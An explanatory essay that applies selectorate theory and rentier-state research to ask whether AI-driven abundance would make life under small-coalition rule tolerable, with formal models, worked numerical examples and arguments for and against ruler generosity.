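# Would AI abundance make life under small-coalition rule tolerable?

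## The question and the terms it needs

A ruler with enough wealth could feed, house and provide medical care for everyone in a country at negligible cost. Selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by what they need to stay in office, predicts that the low cost would not be enough to make the ruler do so. According to the theory, leaders spend on the people who keep them in power, and everyone else benefits only as a side effect.

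The conflict between these two ideas bears on a question about artificial intelligence (AI). If AI made a government enormously rich and left it with little need for its people's work, would life under it be tolerable even if the ruler depended on only a small circle to stay in power? Small-coalition rule is government by a leader who depends on few supporters relative to the population. It includes military juntas, one-party states, most absolute monarchies and many countries that hold elections.

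### Who keeps a leader in power

The short article *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) explains selectorate theory for a general reader. The theory assumes that a leader wants to stay in office, and it classifies everyone else by how much the leader needs them. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of belonging to the group that keeps the leader in power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. If some of its members defect to a rival and the leader cannot quickly replace them, the leader loses power. The sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate are usually written as W and S.

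When Richard I of England died in April 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in choosing his successor from three candidates, so S was 198. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a remote chance of rising to influence, so S was in the many millions while W stayed small. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, places the winning coalition in the central committee for a party autocracy, in some critical group of generals and colonels for a junta, and in a majority or plurality of voters for a democracy. Elections alone do not make W large. Saddam Hussein's Iraq gave every adult a vote, but his survival depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

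Leaders can reward supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as cash, contracts, official posts and police leniency, go only to coalition members. Public goods, such as clean water and disease control, are open to everyone. This literature often counts mass health care and schooling as public goods too, although it is easier to exclude people from a clinic than from a water supply. A benefit that officials restrict to registered citizens may therefore count as a public good in the data even though millions of residents don't receive it.

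An invented example shows why a small coalition is cheaper to reward with private payments than with public goods. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on loyalty in a country of 10 million people, and could either hand it to supporters as cash or build a water system worth $500 to each person. If the leader needs only 1,000 supporters, each can get $1 million in cash, and none would prefer the water. With 5 million supporters, the cash falls to $200 each, so they would prefer the water. The two options are equal at 2 million supporters. The water system is always worth $5 billion to the country as a whole, five times its cost, but the leader's choice depends only on what each supporter gets.

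Small coalitions are cheap for another reason, which has to do with rivals. A challenger can promise coalition members more than they get now, but cannot credibly promise to keep them on after winning, since the new leader will pick a coalition from the whole selectorate. Where W is small and S is large, a defector's chance of a place in it is poor. So members stay loyal for a good deal less than the leader could afford to pay them, and the leader keeps the difference. (The formal model of the theory makes this exact.)

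The article's main example is Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once from 1885 to 1908. As king of Belgium, he depended on an elected government, and he backed public works and laws to protect women and children. He also personally owned the Congo Free State, where his coalition was the Force Publique. Even at its largest, this armed force had fewer than 20,000 men, most of them Africans serving under some 400 Europeans, in a country of tens of millions. His forced-labour economy in ivory and rubber may have killed as many as 10 million people. The comparison is a weak test because the Congolese were also the colonial subjects of a foreign king, and contempt for them might have produced much the same cruelty whatever the size of W.

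Nobody can count a winning coalition directly, which makes the theory hard to test. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built an index from four codings in an existing data set on political institutions. It can take only five values between 0 and 1, and they called their measures "crude and primitive". Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore scores 0.75, the same as India. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Clarke and Stone re-ran the main tests from the theorists' 2003 book and found that the statistical method wrongly attributed to coalition size every effect it shares with democracy in general. After they corrected this error, 33 of 70 reported coefficients lost significance or changed sign. The book's estimate that people in the largest-coalition countries live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in the smallest-coalition countries turned out to be more than four times too large.

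*Power Tool or Dull Blade*, an article on how well the theory fits autocracies, raises the more basic objection that the ideas of a selectorate and a winning coalition are of doubtful use where no working rules govern succession. Two of the theorists, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), have since produced a finer measure. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, they report that it generally outperforms eight standard indicators of regime type in accounting for what governments provide, including among non-democracies. This is encouraging, though they were testing their own measure. Calling a country small-coalition is therefore a judgement, safe enough at the extremes but open to argument in between.

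### Income that needs nobody's work

Most governments depend on taxes, which give even a selfish ruler some interest in how productive the population is. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory (*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, 2008), people produce more when they are healthy, informed and mobile, so a government that taxes them collects more. The theory also includes "free resources", which are revenues such as oil income and foreign aid that the government receives whether or not residents find it worthwhile to work.

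The more common word is rents, meaning income that a ruler receives without needing the population's work or consent. A rentier state is funded mainly by rents instead of taxes on its people. The classic account, Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), acknowledges that every economy contains some rent. It limits the term "rentier state" to states where rent predominates, comes from abroad, takes only a few people to generate and goes mainly to the government. In the Arab oil states at the time, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, and oil supplied more than 90 per cent of budget revenue.

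His description still holds. Daoud (2026), in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, calls Iraq a textbook case because crude oil makes up 97 per cent of its exports and brings in 90 per cent of state income, while extraction employs only a small part of the workforce. The Gulf monarchies have introduced some taxes, but these raise less than 5 per cent of GDP, compared with about 25 per cent in advanced economies. Daoud also counts foreign aid, land sales, Suez Canal revenue and the returns on sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that a state owns) as rents, so a state can run out of oil and still be a rentier.

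Rentier states and small-coalition rule often occur together, but they are distinct. "Rentier" refers to where a state's income comes from, and W is the number of people its leader has to satisfy. Iraq depended on oil under Saddam Hussein and still does now that rival parties contest its elections. The useful cases for this question are rentier states with small coalitions, because their rulers are rich, answer to few people, and could keep most of the income flowing if most of the population stopped working. No other existing governments come as close to the situation that AI might create.

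These governments have used the money both to serve the public and to benefit elites. Beblawi judged public services in the Arab oil states to be usually adequate and sometimes excellent, and people got them free or at very low cost. He also described governments buying land at prices that had little to do with the market, a practice that began in Kuwait as a way to tie notable families to the state. He cited a report that a prince who headed a ministry could expect to draw on its budget.

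Bueno de Mesquita, one of the theory's founders, has treated oil states as a special case. In a Harvard talk published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), he showed that corruption is generally high where coalitions are small, then pointed to a few exceptions. These were petrol states, which in his view don't need corruption because they have "tons of money around". The remark was an aside and is hard to square with Beblawi's prince, but in making it he conceded that great wealth can alter the theory's usual pattern.

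### AI abundance and the meaning of "tolerable"

AI abundance is a supposed future in which AI and robots multiply output many times over with little human labour. No country has yet run its economy without its people's work, and nobody knows who would own the output if one did. The puzzle about rulers assumes that the gains reach the government, either because it owns the machines or because it can tax the few firms that do. AI income would then look much like oil income, except that almost nobody would be needed to produce it, compared with Beblawi's 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. If ownership were spread widely across the population, the government would again depend on taxing large numbers of people, and much of the puzzle would go away.

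"Tolerable" needs pinning down as well, since people who disagree about it are often thinking of different things. Four tests keep these apart:

- Level: how high the material standard of living is for those who receive it.
- Coverage: who receives it, and who is left out.
- Security: how well people's benefits are protected against withdrawal.
- Freedom and say: what people may do and publish, and what influence they have over the decisions that govern them.

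A regime can do very well on level and badly on everything else. In an imagined country of 10 million, automation gives 3 million registered citizens spacious flats, excellent food and better medicine than any hospital offers today. The other 7 million, who are migrants or come from a province that once rebelled, get a bunk and a ration. A citizen who complains online may lose the flat and the clinic card by evening, and no court will hear an appeal. Nobody votes, and anyone who wants to leave must apply for a permit.

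The affordability argument is mostly about level, and perhaps coverage. According to this argument, a rich enough ruler will provide for everyone because doing so costs almost nothing. Very little goodwill, or a mild preference for a quiet country, would be reason enough to do it.

According to the incentive argument, a ruler provides only what staying in power requires, even if providing more would be cheap. A ruler who needs only a small coalition's support does not have to look after anyone else, and even trivial spending on other people would bring no political return.

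These two arguments contradict each other less than they appear to. Selectorate theory explains what a leader must pay to keep the coalition loyal, but not what happens to the money left over. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita said leaders might spend it on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or might prefer a Swiss bank account. Under AI abundance, the surplus could be larger than any sum a government has ever had, so a great deal would depend on what rulers do with money that nobody can make them spend. Some might well be generous, but whatever people received would depend on one person's inclination, and a successor with the same wealth and the same small coalition would be free to stop it.

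## The argument that a rich ruler could afford to be generous

The affordability argument is usually about a ruler who alone commands a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically every task. The AI runs the economy and the army, so the ruler no longer needs the population's work and has no reason to fear its anger. Pessimists conclude that ordinary people would lose all their bargaining power and therefore get nothing. Advocates of the argument agree that people would lose their bargaining power, but not that they would get nothing as a result. They think past rulers mistreated people mainly because they benefited from it or because kindness was dangerous, and that neither would be true of this ruler.

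### Four premises

The argument holds only if generosity costs the ruler almost nothing and the ruler cares at least slightly about other people's welfare. Secure power must also remove the fear and greed that caused most past cruelty, and a truthful AI adviser must remove the ignorance that caused disasters such as famines.

Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing, so advocates of this argument expect even weak goodwill to produce large gifts once giving is nearly free. They contrast this with late Russian serfdom, when a noble who freed his serfs stood to lose much of his income, and some of the worst treatment came from landowners close to ruin. On this reading, the nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic, and many would have freed their serfs if machines had worked the fields. The example makes it plausible that people with weak goodwill behave badly when generosity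 is expensive. History offers less evidence of how they behave when generosity is free, because rulers and landowners have almost never been in that position.

The third premise is about fear. Deposed monarchs and dictators have often faced execution, sometimes with their families, so a ruler who fears being deposed has reason to spy on people, censor them and make examples of critics. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) grants that leaders who were certain to stay in power for ever would have no rational reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents, but adds that they could still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

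Advocates support the fourth premise with examples from communist agriculture. A Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that Ryazan would triple its meat production. The region slaughtered so much livestock in the attempt that it crippled production for years, and the party chief killed himself. In China, Mao Zedong's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which eat crop pests as well as grain, made a famine worse. Neither leader wanted these results, and an adviser who could forecast harvests and had no career to protect would have warned them both. But ignorance doesn't explain everything that happened in China. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign behind the famine, was going badly, but Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign.

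One advocate puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler with such an AI at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. These are personal guesses, which he calls highly uncertain, and he bases them on no data or model. He would prefer that nobody built such an AI until people understood it better, and he defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks many rivals, each with an AI that could invent weapons, would be more dangerous.

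### What 1 per cent would buy

The first premise is the easiest to check. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is about $14,400 for each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If AI multiplied output a hundredfold, a ruler of the whole world could keep 99 per cent and still distribute as much as the world produces today, giving each person about $14,400 a year, or $57,600 to a family of four.

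Most people alive today would be better off with that income. Hadshar notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The payment would be about thirteen times that amount, before adjusting for differences in local prices.

The result depends on the growth as much as on the 1 per cent. Annual payments per head, in today's dollars, would be:

| Share the ruler gives away | No growth | Output grows tenfold | Output grows a hundredfold |
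|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $14 | $144 | $1,440 |
| 1% | $144 | $1,440 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $1,440 | $14,400 | $144,000 |

Output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 156 years to rise a hundredfold. At 30 per cent, which no large economy has ever sustained, it would take about 18. What the money would buy is also uncertain. Machines might make food and medical treatment very cheap, while land in a pleasant place could cost more than ever.

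The calculation also assumes that one ruler controls the world's output and pays everyone in the world. If the wealth were concentrated in one or two countries, a ruler there could give 1 per cent to the citizens, who would do very well, and nothing to anyone abroad. Most of the world's population would then depend on a foreign government, which would have even less reason to help them than to help its own citizens, however little that help cost.

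AI companies today earn far less than these sums. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and Anthropic bases its figure on 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a figure of about $50 billion at the end of November for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

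Together these make $131 billion, or about $16 a year for each person in the world. One per cent of that would be 16 cents each. The sum is rough, because the dates differ and, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had earlier cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure at nearly $70 billion, which would raise the total only to $18 a head. Revenue is also not the same as spare money. Anthropic's commitments have climbed to nearly $901 billion, according to The Business Times, as it pays for the infrastructure its models run on.

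The 1 per cent argument is about an economy that doesn't exist yet. If that economy did arrive, a ruler's gifts would grow in proportion to the ruler's wealth under some simple assumptions. Suppose a ruler has wealth R, gives T to the population and spends the rest on personal projects. Suppose also that each doubling of either amount adds a fixed amount of satisfaction, and that this amount is 99 times as large for the projects as for the gift. The ruler then maximises 0.99 log(R − T) + 0.01 log T, and the best choice is T = 0.01R. The population gets 1 per cent at every level of wealth, so a hundredfold rise in R multiplies the gift by a hundred.

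Now suppose the trillionth dollar spent on the projects pleases the ruler as much as the first. The ruler maximises (R − T) + b log T, where R is the ruler's wealth, T is the amount given to the population, and b measures concern for the population. The best choice is T = b, as long as the ruler has that much. Any wealth beyond b goes into the projects, so the gift stays the same however rich the ruler becomes.

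Both rulers care about other people, and the second might start out giving more than the first. The affordability argument works only if growing wealth can satisfy the ruler's other wants. One person can use only so much food, housing and medical care, but the desire for conquest or for outdoing a rival may have no such limit.

### Competition between rulers

The most serious objection to this argument is that rulers compete with each other. If several rulers have powerful AI, whatever one spends on idle citizens is unavailable for factories, research and weapons. A richer world doesn't ease this pressure, because the rivals are richer too. Over time, the rulers who care least about their people would tend to win. Critics therefore doubt that scarcity would ever end for a government that had to keep up with a rival, however much it produced.

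Advocates reply that such an arms race would probably be short. They argue that governments can't pile up weapons indefinitely without either using them or reaching some settlement, and that 1 per cent of a fast-growing economy would keep people comfortable in the meantime.

A standard economic model of contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, helps show where the two sides differ. Two rulers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of their combined spending. Each does best to spend 25 if the other does, so together they spend 50 and 50 is left. If the prize is worth 10,000, they spend 5,000 and 5,000 is left. Competition wastes half the prize in both cases, but the remainder grows with output, leaving plenty to pay the population.

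The outcome changes when a small lead in spending matters more. If each ruler's chance of winning depends on the square of spending, both rulers spend 50 and together use up the entire prize. The same happens with a prize of any size. Powerful AI could produce a contest like this, because the side with the better system might use it to build the next one faster. It could also produce a stalemate in which extra weapons add little, as large nuclear arsenals arguably have. Nobody knows which is more likely, so competition is a reason to doubt the 1 per cent argument but doesn't refute it.

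Generosity might also gradually reduce a ruler's influence, even without fighting. Suppose two rulers start with equal wealth. If gifts limit one ruler's wealth to growing 29 per cent a year while the other's grows 30 per cent, the generous ruler will have less than half the rival's wealth after a century. Whether this matters depends on what the rival can do with the extra wealth.

Some kinds of competition would help ordinary people. The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* includes a scenario in which today's billionaires become immortal god-kings of separate colony worlds and attract subjects by offering better living conditions. The scenario is science fiction, as the essay acknowledges, but cities and countries already compete for residents. Such competition helps people only if they can leave and other rulers want them. A ruler with robots has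 no economic need for subjects and would have to want them for company or prestige.

A related argument is that seizing more power should appeal less to rivals within a country as their selfish wants are met. A poorly paid colonel might risk his life in a coup because success would transform it, but one who already has a fine house, excellent medicine and every convenience would be risking all of them for a larger share of goods he can hardly use. If this is right, abundance could make ruling circles calmer, which would give rulers less reason to treat everyone as a threat.

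But a faction that expects its enemies to destroy it if they take power has a reason to strike first, however well its members live. Disputes over religion or national identity don't shrink as incomes rise, either. AI might also make coups easier. Hadshar points out that plotters have so far needed many people to help them, whereas a small group with a large AI workforce might seize a government with no human assistance. The colonel would then have less to gain from a coup, but attempting one might also be much less risky.

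### What the ruler might want instead

A ruler with no rivals would still have to choose how to spend the money. Critics doubt that the ruler would choose first to spend it on people as they are, with all their faults. With sufficiently advanced technology, the ruler might design more agreeable companions, or favour some of the existing population and discard the rest. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar scenario, in which plutocrats settle the galaxy with their own descendants or with genetically engineered people, and after a few thousand years the poor who stayed on Earth are a negligible share of the human race.

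The reply is that a ruler can pursue these projects and still be generous, since someone who wants a galaxy can have nearly all of it and leave the people of Earth very rich. This is a fair point about the quantity of resources, but it is less convincing when the ruler wants the particular resources that other people need, such as the land they live on.

The case of Leopold II, who governed the Belgians decently and the Congolese atrociously, raises the same problem. Critics take his record to show that the same person treats people worse as the difference in power grows. Advocates answer that he wanted rubber and needed forced labour to get it, whereas a ruler with robots wouldn't need anyone's labour. But rulers have also abused people whose work they didn't need. The early United States had little use for the labour of Native Americans and drove them off their land. Advocates count that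 as greed too, since the settlers wanted the land. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. Abundance would protect people only if they weren't in the way of something the ruler wanted, and rulers could still want their land, which AI can't make more of.

A further objection is that the world can already afford to end the worst poverty but hasn't done so. Giving $3 a day outright to 800 million of the world's poorest people would cost $876 billion a year, or about 0.7 per cent of world output. That is less than the 1 per cent that advocates expect from a future ruler. The failure to spend it suggests that people are less generous than the argument requires.

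Part of the answer is that nobody controls world output, so each government and each rich person can leave the job to others. Money also doesn't easily reach people in war zones or under obstructive governments. Hadshar reports that the three richest men are worth over $1 trillion between them. Even if they gave away all of it, they could fund the payments for little more than a year. A sole ruler a hundred times richer than today's world would have nobody else to leave the job to and would barely notice the cost.

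This reply works better for billionaires than for governments. Rich states could pay much more than they do without much hardship to their taxpayers, and they choose not to. The affordability argument can still hold, because a ruler with a vastly larger fortune might need only a little goodwill to give enough. But present behavior doesn't support the idea that people reliably do good just because it is cheap.

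The ruler might also be worse than the average person. Hadshar thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits. She allows that selection could favour better people if someone unusually competent reluctantly took control to stop a reckless race, but she considers this unlikely. Advocates agree that callous and sadistic people are over-represented among the powerful, but point out that kindness also helps in politics, since leaders often rise by winning people's trust.

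Selection could greatly raise the chance of a malevolent ruler. If 1 person in 100 is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as anyone else to win total power, the chance of a malevolent ruler is about 9 per cent, which is near the top of the advocate's range for very bad outcomes. If they were fifty times as likely to win, the chance would be about a third. Both multipliers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real one, but we can't infer how decent the winner would be from the assumption that most people are decent.

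Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone might insist on improving them. A devout ruler could provide splendid housing and require worship in return. Another might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to remake the national character, as Soviet leaders did in trying to create a "new man". Advocates expect that basically decent people would see the control of thought as wrong, and they regard some compulsory praise of the ruler as a minor drawback in an otherwise excellent life. Even if a comfortable life on such terms would be good, imposed beliefs can affect who gets it. If housing and medical care depend on professing the right faith, people who refuse lose them, even though the ruler could easily afford to provide for them.

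### Whether secure power would improve the ruler

The boldest form of the argument holds that power, far from corrupting, could make even a bad ruler kinder. Advocates argue that people become harsher when they compete and feel threatened, as rulers have throughout their lives. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be the first in history to be physically safe. Over decades or centuries, such a person could think without fear, listen to critics and ask an honest adviser whether they had a point. Old grudges would fade, and most people would rather spend a very long life as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

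Psychologists have never studied anyone in this position, so the evidence is indirect. Circumstances do shape behaviour, and fear does make people worse. But Hadshar argues that even a well-meaning ruler with nothing to fear would have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests. The ruler would be strongly tempted to drop those interests whenever they became inconvenient, and would face no penalty for doing so.

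Comfort may not encourage reflection either. People often change their moral views after a failure or a quarrel, or because somebody forces them to listen. A ruler who never had to hear bad news could fill a very long life with entertainment. One critic asks what would become of a three-year-old if an AI granted every wish and the child faced difficulty only by request. That child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult.

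Advocates argue partly that a ruler with enough time will probably be generous eventually. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that the ruler gives the AI a permanent order to make everyone's life better. After 50 years, the chance that the ruler has given it is 84 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But the ruler might give a different permanent order first, such as one to alter their own mind so that they stop caring about strangers. If the daily chance of such an order is 3 in 10,000, the generous order comes first only one time in four, no matter how long the ruler lives. More time helps only if generous choices are more likely to be permanent than selfish or foolish ones.

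An honest AI adviser wouldn't guarantee that a rich ruler became generous. Advocates reason that a superintelligence capable of outwitting the world would have to be able to tell truth from flattery, so a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it and would remember asking. But plenty of rulers have knowingly surrounded themselves with flatterers. An honest adviser also has to choose which truths to raise and how to put them. One AI might point out contradictions in how the ruler treats other people, while another might recommend a religion or a political creed that really would make the ruler happier. Whoever trained the AI would strongly influence the ruler's moral education, and the ruler could order changes to the training.

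The argument is also harder to apply to small-coalition rule, because the ruler is supposed to improve once nobody can remove them. A leader who depends on generals, party bosses or the engineers who run the AI can still be betrayed, and so still has the fears that are supposed to disappear. AI might eventually make those supporters unnecessary. To get there, the leader would have to push aside powerful people who could see what was happening, and those years could be as dangerous as any in the history of autocracy. Advocates concede that the transition might be bad, but the people who lived through it would benefit little from a ruler who became kind a century later.

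### Could, would want to, would keep doing so

The best supported part of the argument is that a ruler *could* provide for everyone, which follows if growth is large enough, the ruler controls the proceeds and rivals don't force the ruler to spend them all. Whether the ruler *would want to* depends on one person's character and ambitions. A ruler whose other wants were satisfied might need only mild goodwill to provide for most people, but that goodwill would do little for those who stood in the way of a favourite project.

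Even a ruler who chose to be generous could later stop. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. It describes a world in which 10,000 people own all the automated production and trade only with one another. They might agree to a tax that paid everyone else an income, but nobody outside the group could make them continue it. Strikes would be useless because nobody wanted the labour, and robot soldiers would not hesitate to fire on a crowd. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that growth might be so spectacular that no individual, however greedy, could absorb it all, and some would trickle down. This is a version of the argument that a rich ruler could afford to be generous, and it doesn't establish how much would trickle down or for how long.

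The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the essay, objects that states collect taxes by force and so don't depend on owners' benevolence. In a democracy, voters would keep their formal power over the state even if their labour were worthless. He adds that power often outlasts the strength behind it. Shareholders control factories they could never defend in person, because everyone expects the law to uphold their title. A right to an income might last in the same way.

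Christiano's first point offers little reassurance under small-coalition rule, where voters don't control the state. The second applies better, since autocracies also have laws and habits, and a ruler may find it simplest to leave an established payment alone. Christiano also notes that AI that reliably does what its designers intend could make it easier both to build an army loyal to one person and to ensure that machines obey the law. So in principle, a generous ruler could build a permanent guarantee into the systems that run the country and give up the ability to revoke it.

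The advocates themselves expect a secure ruler to avoid permanent commitments, because these would mean giving up freedom. They count on that freedom to let a bad ruler improve, but it would also let a good one stop giving. If there were only a 1 per cent chance each year that the ruler or a successor would permanently end the payments, the payments would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

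## What the selectorate model predicts when wealth grows

A ruler who cares nothing for the population may still have to provide something for it, because clean water provided to please the ruler's supporters also reaches everyone else. The formal version of selectorate theory can be used to calculate how much a ruler would provide for this reason, and whether that amount would grow with the ruler's wealth. The result is more favourable to the affordability argument than verbal summaries of the theory suggest, but it depends on assumptions that might fail if AI supplied the wealth.

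### What the leader must offer

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models politics as a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round the leader has a budget R, buys x units of public goods at a price of p each, and gives g units of private goods to each of the W supporters in the coalition. A unit of private goods costs 1, so total spending is M = px + Wg. The leader keeps the rest, R − M, and can use it for anything. Supporters benefit from both kinds of goods, but each extra unit benefits them less than the one before. People outside the coalition get only the public goods.

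The leader first has to choose a mix. One more unit of public goods costs p, and one more unit of private goods for every supporter costs W, so the size of the coalition acts as the price of private goods. To please supporters as cheaply as possible, the leader adjusts the mix until the last dollar spent on either kind gives a supporter the same extra satisfaction:

V_x / p = V_g / W

Here V_x is a supporter's gain from one more unit of public goods, and V_g is the gain from one more unit of private goods. A larger winning coalition (W) makes private goods more expensive for the leader to provide and pushes the leader towards public goods.

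How much the leader has to spend in total depends on what a challenger can offer, since the challenger must win over at least one of the leader's supporters. The challenger's strongest possible bid is to spend the entire budget R in the first round, but not in later rounds. A defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader, described earlier as doubtful, is W/S, because the new leader settles on a permanent coalition of congenial people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

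Let v(M) be a supporter's satisfaction when a leader spends M in the best way, and u(M) the part of it that comes from public goods alone. The discount factor δ is the value of a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Leaving out a small term for personal liking, which the theorists let shrink towards zero, the leader spends the amount m that solves

v(m) = (1 − δ) v(R) + δ [(W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m)]

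The left side is a loyal supporter's payoff per round. The right side is a defector's payoff, which is one round of the challenger's full budget followed by an uncertain outcome, either a place in the new coalition or life outside it.

The leader's wealth matters in this equation because the challenger would inherit it. A richer treasury lets a rival promise more, so the leader has to spend more to keep the same people loyal. The ruler in the model still provides only enough to stay in power, but that amount rises with R.

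This assumes that whoever takes office also takes over the income. For example, a general who seizes power in an oil state gains control of the oil wells. If an AI system obeyed only the present ruler and a usurper couldn't make it work, a challenger would have little to promise supporters. The ruler's wealth could then grow a thousandfold without the ruler having to pay supporters more to stay loyal.

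The model also simplifies by assuming that all supporters carry equal weight, receive equal rewards, and are certain to keep their places as long as the leader survives. It assumes that leaders want office first and money second. The incumbent always wins in equilibrium, so the model shows how much a leader must spend to stay in power but doesn't estimate the risk of losing it. The equation holds only while W is no more than about half of S. Above that, a leader can survive by denying the challenger a coalition, and several of the results reverse.

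The model also leaves out what people outside the coalition earn for themselves, which in most countries is the larger part of their living standard. This omission matters less for the question about AI, because if machines did nearly all the work, those people might have little besides what the ruler provided.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real country. The selectorate has 1,000,000 members and the leader's budget is 1,000,000. A unit of public goods costs 10,000, and the discount factor is 0.9. A supporter's satisfaction is √x + √g, where x is the private goods they receive and g is public goods, so quadrupling either good doubles the satisfaction it gives. One ruler needs 100 supporters and another needs 500,000, the most the equation allows.

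With square roots, a leader spends the fraction W/(p + W) of total outlays on public goods. That is about 1 per cent for the first ruler and 98 per cent for the second. The equation for total spending becomes

m/R = [(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S − δ(1 − W/S) × W/(p + W))]²

For the first ruler, the expression inside the square brackets is 0.1/0.991, so the ruler spends 1.02 per cent of the budget, or 10,182. About 101 of this goes on public goods and buys 0.0101 units. Each of the 100 supporters gets private goods worth about 101, and the ruler keeps nearly 990,000. For the second ruler, the expression is 0.1/0.1088, so the ruler spends 84.4 per cent of the budget. Nearly all of it goes on public goods and buys 82.8 units for the population.

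People under the second ruler therefore get about 8,200 times as many public goods, although the two treasuries are equally rich. The second ruler has to spend 83 times as much in total and devotes a 99 times larger share of that spending to public goods. The total is higher because the second ruler's supporters would keep most of their benefits under a new leader, so the ruler must spend more to keep them loyal. The first ruler's 100 favourites would almost certainly lose all their privileges.

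The figure of 8,200 depends heavily on the discount factor. If supporters valued next round's rewards at only half of today's, the first ruler would have to spend 25 per cent of the budget instead of 1 per cent, and the gap would shrink to about 385. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, impatient supporters care more about the challenger's opening bribe and less about exclusion later, so they cost more to keep.

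How secure the supporters feel also matters. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points out that Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Kim Jong-Un all purged their own inner circles, which the original model rules out. If supporters are as unsure of keeping their places under the present leader as under a challenger, the leader has to match the challenger's offer and spend the entire budget. In the example, the first ruler would then provide 0.99 units instead of 0.0101, and the gap would fall to 99-fold. Zeilberger concedes that Stalin and Amin hardly fit the prediction that insecure supporters lead to more public goods. Perhaps their purges had also weakened every possible challenger, leaving their supporters with no better alternative.

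### More money or cheaper public goods

Both rulers in the example provide in exact proportion to the budget, R, so each provides a hundred times as much if the budget grows a hundredfold. The first ruler would need a budget of about 8.2 billion to match what the second provides with 1 million. Growing from 1 million to 8.2 billion would take about 305 years at 3 per cent a year, or about 34 years at 30 per cent. By then the first ruler would keep more than 8.1 billion each round, and each of the 100 supporters would receive private goods worth about 828,000.

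The effect of falling prices depends on which prices fall. If every good becomes a hundred times cheaper, the result is the same as a hundredfold rise in the budget. The first ruler's choice changes much more if only public goods become a hundred times cheaper.

| Case | Public goods when W = 100 | Public goods when W = 500,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0101 | 82.8 | about 8,200-fold |
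| Budget 100 times larger | 1.01 | 8,279 | about 8,200-fold |
| All goods 100 times cheaper | 1.01 | 8,279 | about 8,200-fold |
| Public goods alone 100 times cheaper | 165 | 9,980 | about 60-fold |

In the last case, one more unit of public goods costs the first ruler 100, the same as one more unit of private goods for each of 100 supporters, so the ruler splits spending evenly between the two. Provision of public goods rises about 16,000-fold, even though the ruler is no kinder and depends on no more people than before.

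It is hard to say which of these cases AI would resemble. It might make teaching and diagnosis very cheap while seaside land, old paintings and high office stayed scarce. Public goods would then become cheaper relative to the things courtiers want, and a self-interested ruler would rely on them more. If machines could supply courtiers with yachts and palaces just as cheaply, everyone would get more, but the gap would remain.

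On these assumptions, the model predicts that growth would improve public services under small-coalition rule. If wealth grew about 8,200-fold, the first ruler's subjects would have the standard of public services that the second ruler's people have today. They would still have no say, and their neighbours under an equally wealthy ruler with a large coalition would have thousands of times more public services.

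### Wealth and the size of the coalition

The comparison so far has held W constant while R grew. A richer ruler also has more to gain by making W smaller. In the example, a ruler who cut the coalition from 500,000 supporters to 100 would keep about 834,000 more each round. With a budget a hundred times larger, the gain would be about 83 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders have "huge incentives" to engineer a small coalition when oil, aid or other free resources bring in a lot of revenue.

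Supporters normally resist attempts to shrink the coalition, since any of them might be removed, so leaders who want to shrink it have to act by surprise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who called Iraq's leading officials to a meeting on 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president, and announced that he had discovered a plot. He named 68 alleged conspirators one at a time, and guards removed those who wouldn't leave. The regime later executed 22 of them. The remaining officials cheered him as they realised they had survived.

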